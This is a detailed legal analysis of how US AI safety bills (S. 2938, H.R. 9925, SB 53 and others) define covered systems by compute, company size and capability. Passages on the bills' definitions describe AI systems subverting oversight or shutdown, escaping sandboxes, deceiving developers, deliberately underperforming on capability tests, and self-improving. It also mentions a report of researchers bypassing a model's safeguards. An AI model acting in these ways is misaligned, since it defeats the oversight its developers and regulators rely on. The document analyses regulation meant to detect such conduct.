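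Two companies can also cross the threshold together. If the developer releases its model after the first stage and another firm does the reinforcement learning, the finished system may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, although neither company used that many. On a literal reading, only the second firm has produced an advanced system. The bill also has no rule for a small model trained on a larger model's answers. The small model's own training may be far below the threshold, and the definition leaves open whether the larger model's training counts too.

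The bill also relies on each company to count its own operations, because only a covered developer must give the Energy Department information about its training. A company that leaves out some operations and arrives at 9.9 × 10^25 can conclude that the bill does not cover it and that it owes the department no records. S. 3312 has a similar weakness, because a company decides for itself whether its system poses a significant risk. Counting operations leaves less room for judgment than assessing risk, however, and computing records could later show whether the company was right.

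### Developers and deployment

All of the bill's duties apply to a "covered advanced artificial intelligence system developer", a person that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Any one of these activities is enough, so a company that buys a finished model becomes its developer even if it trained nothing. In federal law, "person" normally includes individuals as well as companies. Read literally, the definition therefore includes an engineer who writes code for the system, though a court would probably treat the employer as the developer.

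A bank that rents a model from OpenAI neither owns nor modifies it and is outside the definition. Whether the definition covers a software firm that adapts someone else's model depends on whether the firm "substantially modifies" it, a phrase the bill does not define. Retraining a model for several months presumably qualifies. Training it on a few thousand medical questions might not qualify if the measure is the amount of training, but it might if the measure is the change in the product's purpose. This may be the most important gap in the bill for small firms that build on large open models, since the penalty for guessing wrong is at least $1 million a day.

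The definition of a developer also includes "taking steps to initiate a training run", so a company can be a covered developer before it has a finished model, and the department could ask for information during training. However, the clause refers to a training run of an advanced system, defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and no such system exists when the run starts. To give the clause any effect, a court would have to apply it to runs that the developer expects to pass the threshold. A company that planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations but continued past 10^26 would become a covered developer partway through the run. The bill doesn't specify how early the first "step" can come, or whether reserving a data center would count.

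To "deploy" an advanced system is to release, sell or otherwise provide access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download counts as deployment. Renting out access to a model on the developer's servers presumably does too, since the ban on deployment would otherwise not apply to ChatGPT, but the wording could be clearer because the model never leaves the developer's custody.

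Use inside the company is not deployment, so a laboratory could run thousands of copies of an unreleased model to write its software and conduct its research without deploying it. The duty to take part in testing narrows this gap, because it applies to developers whether or not they deploy anything. A laboratory might still argue that a model it built only for its own research is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". That argument would be harder to make for a model that helps build products the laboratory sells nationwide.

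### Testing without a pass mark

A covered developer must participate in an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which the Energy Department would have to set up within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It must also provide, on request, whatever the Secretary of Energy needs to run the program. This may include the system's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. A company's weights are among its most valuable secrets, since anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. The bill's list also includes an "interface engine", probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model.

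Under S. 2938, a developer that fails in either duty may not deploy the system. The fine for breaking the duties or the ban is "not less than $1,000,000 per day", or at least $365 million for a year of violations. The bill sets no maximum, whereas S. 3312 caps its fines. The minimum is the same for a start-up as for one of the world's largest companies.

The bill's text contains no safety criteria and no approval step. The department tests the system and gives the developer a formal report on the risks it finds, along with recommended safeguards. A developer that has cooperated fully can release a system even if the report is alarming. Some press accounts described a stricter bill. Reason (2025) wrote that developers would have to submit information about their models for "testing and approval". According to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems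 going to market* (2025), no developer could offer a model to consumers until it met the bill's safety criteria. In the sponsors' announcement, which Capitol Releases archived, Blumenthal said the bill would ensure that a federal entity was "on the lookout", which fits the text better than "approval" does.

The department would still have some power over timing. The bill does not define participation or set a deadline for completing tests, so officials could argue that a developer has not participated until testing is finished. They could also keep requesting material, and a developer that refused a valid request would lose the right to deploy. A developer could answer that it complies once it has joined the program and provided everything the department requested.

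The ban would take effect as soon as the bill became law, up to 90 days before there was a program to join. The bill has no exemption for models already on the market, and a company that kept selling access to one would still be deploying it. A court is unlikely to fine a company for not joining a program that does not exist yet, but the developers of existing models would have to join once it opened.

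Much of the program's purpose is to collect evidence for later laws. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and proposals for monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which works on catastrophic AI risks, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), largely because it would help the government follow a fast-changing field.

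These aims make a crude coverage test easier to defend. The developer of a harmless protein model covered by the test has to cooperate with testing but can still sell the model, and the department learns that it is harmless. But the department collects no evidence about a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. How often that would happen depends on how closely training compute correlates with danger. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

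### Incidents, loss of control and scheming

S. 2938 also contains long definitions of the harms that worry its sponsors. These set out what the department should look for but don't affect which systems the bill covers. The bill covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations even if it has never misbehaved, but not one trained with 5 × 10^25 that deceives its developers. The term "artificial superintelligence" doesn't affect coverage either, since the bill defines it only for the program's studies and proposals. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gave systems that may attain superintelligence as an example of those whose developers would have to take part, but the requirement would apply only because of the compute used in training.

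The main term is "adverse AI incident". The department must collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause or be part of one. The definition includes:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- scheming behavior
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn a system into a weapon
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
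- an attempt at any of these

The fifth item joins its three harms with "and", so on a literal reading a system that badly damaged civil liberties but left competition and jobs alone would not qualify. The drafters probably meant "or". Testing for this item would be difficult either way, because a model's effect on wages depends on how thousands of employers use it, while its willingness to help with a cyberattack can be tested in a laboratory.

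A "loss-of-control scenario" includes serious failures, such as an AI system subverting oversight or a shutdown mechanism, changing its own safety constraints without authorization, or pursuing goals that its designers did not intend. It also includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", such as a chatbot writing 120 words when its operator set a limit of 100. Only the last item in the definition, which concerns unpredictable behavior, mentions harm to humanity, and because "or" joins the items, each is sufficient by itself.

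If a coverage test used wording this broad, it would cover almost every AI system. The wording is less harmful in a testing program, but it could make the results useless. If every ignored instruction counts as an adverse incident, the probability of an incident is close to 100% for any language model, so it can't be used to identify the dangerous ones. The department would have to separate incidents by severity, which the bill neither requires nor forbids.

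"Scheming behavior" is narrower because it covers only behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding the system's true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight. A model would be scheming if it deliberately did badly on a test of its hacking skills so that its developer would think it harmless, but not if it gave a wrong answer because it didn't know the right one. A chatbot that lied to a customer might not be scheming either, since a customer is not a designer and may not be an operator. Testers would have to judge whether a false answer was deceptive or mistaken, and the bill offers no method for this.

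The definition of an incident does not create a duty to report one. If a covered model escaped its operators' control after release, the developer would have to provide information about it only when the Secretary asked.

### Senator Blackburn's version

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, reused the scheme almost word for word in a much longer 2026 draft bill, U.S. Congress' *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*. The initials of the full title spell "TRUMP AMERICA AI". The draft leaves the bill's number and committee blank. It also covers chatbots, children's safety, copyright and the electricity costs of data centers.

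Title VI of her draft is headed "Risk-based framework for AI systems", but its coverage test is still 10^26 operations, with no measure of risk. It also keeps the same definitions of a developer, deployment, an adverse incident, loss of control and scheming, along with the same duties, minimum fine, deadlines, seven-year limit and reference to an "interface engine".

Blackburn's version of the scheme differs from S. 2938 in two notable ways. S. 2938 writes out its own definition of artificial intelligence, while Blackburn's draft uses the one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but the definitions are so similar that the change is unlikely to affect any large model. Blackburn's draft also leaves out the opening passages of S. 2938, which present the program as a source of data for Congress. Courts sometimes consult such passages when a term is unclear, so without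 them a developer would have a slightly weaker argument that "participate" means only helping the department collect data.

Other parts of the draft could also affect how a court reads Title VI. The general definitions include "covered entity," a term for entities that meet thresholds set by the Federal Trade Commission, such as annual revenue above $500 million. Title VI does not use that term, so small companies are not exempt from Title VI.

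Title VII, on liability for defective AI products, defines "substantial modification", a term similar to "substantially modifies", which S. 2938 leaves undefined. The term means a deliberate change by a deployer that the original developer did not authorize or reasonably expect, and that alters the product's purpose, function, design or intended use. Changes that only reduce risk do not count. The definition applies only within Title VII, but a court might use it to interpret "substantially modifies" in Title VI. That would help firms that adapt other companies' models, because adaptation permitted by the original developer would not be a substantial modification, however much training it involved. A firm could still be a covered developer if it owned the adapted system.

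### The bill in 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal do not appear to have issued a revised text of S. 2938 in 2026. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it, and in June 2026 LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action. In September they wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, citing recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked public websites and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender's (2026) *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* reported on the letter and linked to the 2025 text as the bill they wanted passed.

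Blumenthal urged support for it again at a Senate hearing on September 30. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described the bill he was promoting as an Energy Department testing program and quoted its definition of an adverse incident, including the "and" before "healthy labor markets".

Hawley also introduced a separate AI bill that week with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill does not amend S. 2938.

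## Frontier models and frontier developers: compute combined with company size

In 2026, House members wrote proposals that use the same 10^26 threshold as S. 2938 but give larger companies more duties. They took much of the wording from SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

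The federal definition has gone through three versions. The first appeared in Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The second was in H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced in July. The third was in a revision of that bill that Trahan released in November.

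### The definition of a frontier model

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and the June draft and H.R. 9925 repeat this definition almost word for word. Because it is limited to foundation models, the definition excludes the specialized protein models that S. 2938 can cover.

Like SB 53, both federal texts count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. S. 2938 leaves open whether those later stages count. Under both texts, the model in the earlier example is therefore a frontier model, even though it crosses the threshold only during reinforcement learning. H.R. 9925 counts all "computing for" these stages, which probably includes operations that only generate the model's attempts at a problem.

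The same rule creates uncertainty for firms that adapt other companies' models. Suppose a start-up downloads an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^22 to adapt it to legal work. The total includes the original run, so the adapted model is a frontier model, although the start-up contributed less than 0.01% of the operations. It is less clear whether the start-up is a "frontier developer". H.R. 9925 defines one as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. That quantity could be all the compute behind the model or only the start-up's share. SB 53 refers to the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", which favors counting only the start-up's share, but H.R. 9925 omits those words.

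H.R. 9925 covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but neither it nor S. 2938 makes clear whether a model counts as a frontier model before its training run passes the compute threshold. In California, it is enough that the developer intends to pass the threshold.

### Revenue and spending

The June draft and H.R. 9925 measure company size in different ways:

| Term | SB 53 | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
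|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No size test | Revenue above $50 million in the previous calendar year | No size test |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| Very large frontier developer | Not defined | Not defined | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |

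H.R. 9925 has no size test at its lowest tier, so even a start-up with no revenue has the basic duties if it trains a frontier model. Company size determines only which further duties apply.

The new revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, $50 million over 36 months, averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of what the June draft required. Spending is the harder condition for most companies to meet, since $1 billion over three years averages $333 million a year.

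A laboratory might have had revenue of $10 million, $15 million and $30 million in the past three years, and spent $100 million, $300 million and $700 million on AI. It would not have been a frontier developer under the June draft, because its latest annual revenue was below $50 million. Under H.R. 9925 it would be a large frontier developer, with three-year totals of $55 million in revenue and $1.1 billion in AI spending. A university with annual revenue of $2 billion that spent $150 million to train a single frontier model would have been a large frontier developer under the June draft, assuming that tuition and grants count as revenue, but would have only the basic duties under H.R. 9925.

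A company can train frontier models without spending enough to enter the large tier. At the chip speed used earlier, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The company could train seven such models in three years for less than $1 billion in computing, although staff and failed experiments would add to the total.

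"AI-related development expenditures" include money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The list omits the cost of running finished models for customers. If a company pays $4 billion for a data center and uses half of it for training, about $2 billion would presumably count. Under the bill, that $2 billion would count in full when the company pays it or becomes liable to pay it, even if accountants spread the cost over several years. The spending doesn't have to be on frontier models, so a company's work on self-driving cars counts toward its tier once it has also trained a frontier model.

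A company must meet both the compute and revenue thresholds to count as a large frontier developer. A laboratory that spends $8 billion of its investors' money and sells nothing does not qualify, however powerful its models are. The sponsors may have kept the revenue condition to exempt nonprofit research, but it also exempts a well-funded company that keeps its best model for internal use.

H.R. 9925 measures both figures on the first day of each month, so a company that spends $1 billion can enter the large tier the next month. Under the June draft, a jump in revenue in January 2027 would have had no effect until January 2028. A company can also leave a tier as its older spending falls outside the 36-month window.

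Both federal texts count affiliates' figures toward a developer's size, which prevents a large company from avoiding the duties by placing its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. But they define an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary", while California's definition also includes direct control. Read literally, the federal wording covers a parent that owns its laboratory through a holding company but not one that owns it outright. The drafters can't have wanted that result, and a court would try to avoid it, but a company could argue from the missing word "directly" that a direct parent's figures don't count.

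### Duties at each tier

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The report covers the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output, and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments under the developer's framework. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions and send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It must also report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

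To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company that uses a model only to write its own software has not deployed it and does not have to provide a transparency report, but the incident duty still applies to that model.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It must cover model weight security and decisions about internal use, and meet minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would set. Each year an independent auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework. The company must also register, disclose its main owners and, normally every three months, send the Under Secretary a summary of risks from internal use. These duties partly close the gap for models that a company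 never deploys.

Very large frontier developers must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license. The IVO judges whether a company's commitments are good enough, whereas an auditor checks whether the company has kept them. For example, if a company's framework allowed it to release a model after one afternoon of testing, the company could pass the audit by testing for an afternoon, but the IVO would have to report the weakness. The IVO must submit a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. It has a reason to be strict, because the Under Secretary must revoke its license if models it verified fail to meet the bill's standard, unless it had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice.

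The June draft combined these two reviews into a single "audit and assessment" by an IVO. H.R. 9925 separates them, which lets the sponsors reserve the more demanding review for perhaps a few companies.

Breaches of the reporting and framework rules carry a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. S. 2938 makes $1 million a day the minimum. H.R. 9925 also gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power over frontier developers of any size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

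### Catastrophic risk

The definition of "catastrophic risk" in H.R. 9925 determines what developers must look for, what an IVO assesses and when the Secretary can intervene, but it does not affect which models the bill covers. A risk qualifies only if it meets every part of the definition.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", so a developer need not plan for negligible dangers or ones that nobody could anticipate. The bill does not give a minimum probability. By developing, storing, using or deploying the model, the developer must also "materially contribute" to the harm. This wording better suits cases in which a terrorist does most of the work and a model supplies one missing step. The June draft could have excluded such cases because it required the harm to occur "as a result of" the model's actions.

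The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The sponsors' summary gives these thresholds as "50+" and "$1B+", but exactly 50 victims would not be enough. Property can be intangible, so the theft of valuable data could count. H.R. 9925 adds an exclusion for falls in the value of equity. Otherwise, a failure that cut a company's market value by more than $1 billion might have qualified.

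The harm must also come from "a single incident", a phrase that is in SB 53 but was not in the June draft. H.R. 9925 does not define "incident", so it can be unclear whether a series of harms counts as one. Suppose an AI agent steals $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over three months, for a total of $2 billion. The harm is large enough if the whole campaign is one incident, but if each theft is a separate incident, each is far too small. A developer that wanted to avoid the label would argue that the thefts are separate, though a court would probably treat one continuous operation as one incident.

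Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

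SB 53 requires "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. The federal texts instead require assistance that is not publicly available, so a model that supplies a simple but secret detail could qualify. The June draft did not list cyber weapons, so it would not have covered a criminal who used a model to write malware and then directed the attack himself, since a human was overseeing the conduct. H.R. 9925 covers the malware as a weapon if the model's help was not publicly available.

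The three kinds of conduct in H.R. 9925's definition of catastrophic risk leave out many serious accidents. If a frontier model helping to run a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and kills 60 people, it has not helped build a weapon, evaded anyone's control, or committed the equivalent of murder, which requires intent or something close to it. The plant's system could be critical-impact under S. 3312, but the danger of this accident is not a catastrophic risk under H.R. 9925. The definition also leaves out gradual harms such as discrimination and job losses.

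H.R. 9925 has three exclusions, all of which appear in SB 53. One covers information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. Another covers lawful activity of the federal government and was the only exclusion in the June draft. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

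H.R. 9925 is broader than the June draft on cyber weapons and causation but narrower on repeated harms. It also gives developers clearer defenses.

### Acceptable and imminent risks

Two other definitions build on catastrophic risk. An IVO must assess whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill tells the assessor to consider the probability and magnitude of both, which suggests an expected-value calculation:

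probability of harm × size of harm < expected benefits

For example, suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the model passes. The bill sets no upper limit on the risk that large benefits can justify, though most people would probably find a 1% chance of such a disaster alarming. It also doesn't specify whether a company's own profits count as benefits, or how to compare benefits with deaths, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

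The emergency power depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which H.R. 9925 defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The words "present or impending" describe the risk rather than the harm. If a model could foreseeably help someone build a weapon next year, the risk is arguably present today, even if the harm is a year away. On that reading, "imminent" has almost no effect, and the Secretary could suspend any model with a material catastrophic risk. The sponsors more likely meant that the harm must be close. The bill would be clearer if it referred to imminent harm.

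### Critical safety incidents

The list of events that a developer must report changed more between June and July than the definition of catastrophic risk did.

| Event | SB 53 | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or their alteration or theft | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Included | Included |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Included | Included |
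| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Included | Not listed | Included |
| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls, showing increased catastrophic risk | Included | Not listed | Included |
| Failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures | Not listed | Included | Not listed |

The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the June draft, unlike the state laws, required no actual harm and did not mention deception. H.R. 9925 took California's clauses on deception and on harm from catastrophic risks but kept the June draft's broader clauses on weights and loss of control. It dropped "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which could have made developers report many trivial events, including every time a user tricked a chatbot into answering a question its filters should have blocked.

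Reporting before anyone is hurt is valuable because a thief who copies a model's weights can use them for years, and a regulator that had to wait for a death would learn of the theft too late. The 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's usual 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that has not noticed a break-in is not late.

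"Loss of control" is the hardest of these events to identify, because H.R. 9925 does not define it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, interprets it to include any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The term could mean that, or only a lasting escape in which the developer can no longer stop the model. Depending on the interpretation, a company could report several events a month or none.

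The bill makes an exception for tests only in the clause on deception. A company need not report that a model deceived researchers who had asked it to try, but no similar exception for loss of control covers a model that escapes from a sandbox when researchers ask it to. The company could argue that it never lost control of a test it had designed. That argument works if the model stayed within an outer barrier, but not if it reached the open internet.

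Experience with another reporting law suggests that such questions could stay open for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Four years after Congress passed that act, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. H.R. 9925 requires the Under Secretary to write rules on what counts as a substantial modification, but its list of required rules doesn't include one on loss of control.

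### Errors in the text of H.R. 9925

The copy of H.R. 9925 on Trahan's website dates from July 22, the day before the bill was introduced, and has several drafting errors. The official print may have corrected some of them.

Its definitions are numbered (1) to (22), but other passages refer to them by letter. For instance, a frontier developer is an entity whose model meets the specifications in "subsection (l)", although the section has no such subsection. The letters match the order of the list, so (l), the twelfth letter, refers to the twelfth definition, "frontier model". Likewise, (o) and (v) refer to the definitions of large and very large developers. An earlier version probably used letters, as California's statute does. A court could work out what Congress meant, so the error should not change coverage.

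The definition of "artificial intelligence model" is a more serious problem. H.R. 9925 defines the term by reference to section 5002 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but that section appears to define only "artificial intelligence". The gap affects the whole coverage test, because a frontier model is a kind of foundation model and a foundation model is a kind of artificial intelligence model. The June draft defined a model as a set of weights calculated through machine learning. If a court filled the gap with the 2020 act's definition of artificial intelligence, a model could be any "machine-based system". A chatbot built on three smaller models might then count as one frontier model, as it could count as one advanced system under S. 2938. Under the June definition, it would count as three separate models, each below the threshold.

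The bill, like the June draft, uses "substantial modification" in two incompatible ways. The compute rule counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification" toward the 10^26 threshold. But the bill defines the term as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, which uses no training compute. The conflict could matter for a second round of general training, which developers don't usually call fine-tuning. A developer could argue that this round doesn't count toward the threshold because it changes the model and not its deployment.

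The electronic text of the copy also has a multiplication sign between the 10 and the 26 in the threshold, which read literally would mean 260 operations. The sign may only reflect how the file stores a superscript, and the sponsors' summary correctly gives the figure as 10²⁶.

### Trahan's revision

Trahan's November revision adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own. The paper also reports that the revision sets a federal minimum for AI rules, whereas H.R. 9925 would displace some state laws. Its summary of the revision mentions no change to the compute threshold or the company tiers.

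The July definition handles self-improvement poorly. Suppose a laboratory lets a model design and train its successor, and the staff no longer understand the result. The first model has not built a weapon or committed a crime, and it has not evaded control, because the laboratory told it to do the work. A single incident with more than 50 victims would also be hard to foresee, yet the process could produce a model that later causes one.

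The effect of adding self-improvement as a category depends on whether the revision keeps the old limits. If a developer still had to foresee 51 deaths in one incident, it could usually conclude that self-improvement did not qualify. If self-improvement counts by itself, large developers would have to address it in their frameworks even if they foresaw no specific disaster, provided the revision keeps H.R. 9925's structure. AI already does part of the work of training new models, so the regulator might then have to decide how much automation makes ordinary research count as self-improvement.

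### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes federal safety requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence" and duties for "frontier labs". It is a summary and gives neither a compute threshold nor a revenue figure. Both phrases could fit a test like H.R. 9925's, a capability test, or a list of companies chosen by a regulator.

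The release describes an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This wording avoids the difficulty with "imminent catastrophic risk" because it concerns how soon the danger could cause harm, not only whether a risk exists now. The final text may use different words.

Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service carried in part, refers to "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". This phrase is a description, not a definition. Like a compute threshold, it rests on the assumption that the most advanced models are the most dangerous. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, September 2026) calls for the law to require independent monitors at all AI companies. A bill that followed this literally would have no size test, but the essay does not propose statutory language.

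The coverage test matters more in Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, than in H.R. 9925. If H.R. 9925 wrongly covers a harmless model from a small company, the company has to publish a report. Under a licensing law, the same mistake keeps the model off the market until an official approves it. The sponsor of a licensing law therefore has a stronger reason to set a high threshold, but a dangerous model just below that threshold would escape a much stronger safeguard.

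### Regulating companies or models

The tiers in H.R. 9925 reflect an argument for regulating the companies that build powerful AI, not just each model. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office calls the bill a "risk-based framework", although the tiers depend on revenue and spending. Obernolte said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The approach resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large frontier companies.

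Security and internal oversight duties suit a company better than a single product because many dangers come from how the company operates as a whole. A thief who breaks into a laboratory may find the weights of several models and the research needed to build the next one. Managers who ignore warnings about one model will probably ignore them about another.

Company-wide measures are also harder to evade. A developer can keep its models below 10^26 operations by dividing its work among several of them, or by training a small model on a larger one's answers. It can't hide its total spending as easily, because investors and tax authorities also want to see its accounts. Company-wide measures also place the cost of compliance on companies that can afford it. A $2 million annual audit would be a minor expense for a company that spends $1 billion on AI, but it could put a start-up with a budget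 of $5 million out of business.

H.R. 9925 gains only some of these advantages, because its duties still concern frontier models. A very large developer's framework must apply to each of its frontier models, but a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations does not count as one, however much the company spends. The company can release that model without a transparency report, even if the model learned most of its abilities from a much larger one. A law that regulated companies more fully would require the largest developers to assess any model that might be dangerous.

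The main objection is that a small firm can build a dangerous system. It could download an open model and train it further on virus research, at a tiny fraction of the original cost, or build a specialized biological model from scratch. Revenue is an especially weak guide to danger because it measures sales, and a firm with rich investors could build such a system without having any customers. Spending is somewhat better because it reflects how much AI work a company does, but a regulator can learn little from it about what that work produced.

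H.R. 9925 partly meets this objection by subjecting small developers of frontier models to the basic duties and to emergency orders. But the basic duties don't include testing. A transparency report must contain the results of assessments conducted under a framework, and only large developers need to have a framework. A start-up with a frontier model could comply with a report that lists no assessments, and the Secretary would have little evidence on which to base an emergency order. Small firms that stay below 10^26 operations have no duties under the bill.

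Supporters of company-based rules can answer that the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first. If a very large developer finds that its latest model can help design a virus, the government has some warning before smaller firms catch up. This approach works only if the largest companies report what they find and officials have enough time to act. It also doesn't protect against a small firm that finds a dangerous technique first.

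A developer's size is a good guide to whether it can afford an audit, but a poor guide to whether its model needs testing. The sponsors could limit the expensive reviews to large developers and still require every frontier developer to do a basic risk assessment before release. The assessment would cost a small firm far less than an annual audit, and a firm that can pay about $140 million to train a model can probably afford it.

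## Coverage by capability, and the definition of superintelligence

A capability-based definition depends on what a model can do, not on its training budget or its owner's revenue. It can cover a small firm's model that helps people design a virus and leave out a huge model that can do nothing dangerous. But someone has to test what the model can do, and the result often depends on how much effort they put into testing.

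### Shown, easily added and intended capabilities

Bills describe a system's capability by what it does in tests, what someone could easily modify it to do, or what its maker designed it to do.

To prove that a system "exhibits" a capability, a tester needs a set of tasks and a score that counts as success. If the definition compares AI with people, the tester also needs people's results on the same tasks. One success is strong evidence of the capability, but a failure is weaker evidence against it, because the same model might have succeeded with a better prompt, a web browser or a hundred attempts. The developer knows its model best but has little reason to prove that a law covers it. A law that defines AI by capability therefore needs outside testers, or rules on how thoroughly the developer must test.

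Safeguards can also hide a capability from a tester who sees only the model's refusals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find and exploit security flaws, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

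The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" appears in S. 2938's definition of superintelligence and in the first summary of the Sanders bill. It addresses part of this problem by keeping a developer from escaping coverage through safety training that is easily undone. Applying it requires someone to try the modification, which usually takes access to the model's weights. Anyone can do this with an open model, but a closed model has to be tested by the developer or a government laboratory with a copy.

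Neither text defines "easily". If $500 of extra training enables a model to design pathogens, the phrase surely applies. A change that takes 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million at the chip price used earlier, which Google could easily afford but most criminals could not. A clever prompt is probably not a modification, because it leaves the system unchanged. But if a prompt alone can elicit the capability, a prosecutor could argue that the system already exhibits it.

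Intended capability is the easiest to establish early. The evidence is in the developer's plans, choice of training data and marketing, and most of it exists before training starts. But a general chatbot can answer many toxicology questions that nobody designed it to answer, and a developer can keep incriminating plans out of its files.

### The Romney bill of 2024

S. 5616, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced, uses capability to narrow a compute test. Under the U.S. Congress text, a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model" must meet three conditions:

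- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- It is either broadly capable and general-purpose, or "designed to produce outputs" relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.
- Users in the United States can access it.

A weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations meets the first condition but not the second, so S. 5616 excludes it, whereas S. 2938 would cover it. S. 5616 covers a protein model of the same size because of its field, although H.R. 9925 would exclude it because it isn't a foundation model. The second condition doesn't require a model to be dangerous. A model that identifies birds from their songs meets it because its outputs relate to biology, and only the compute threshold excludes most such models.

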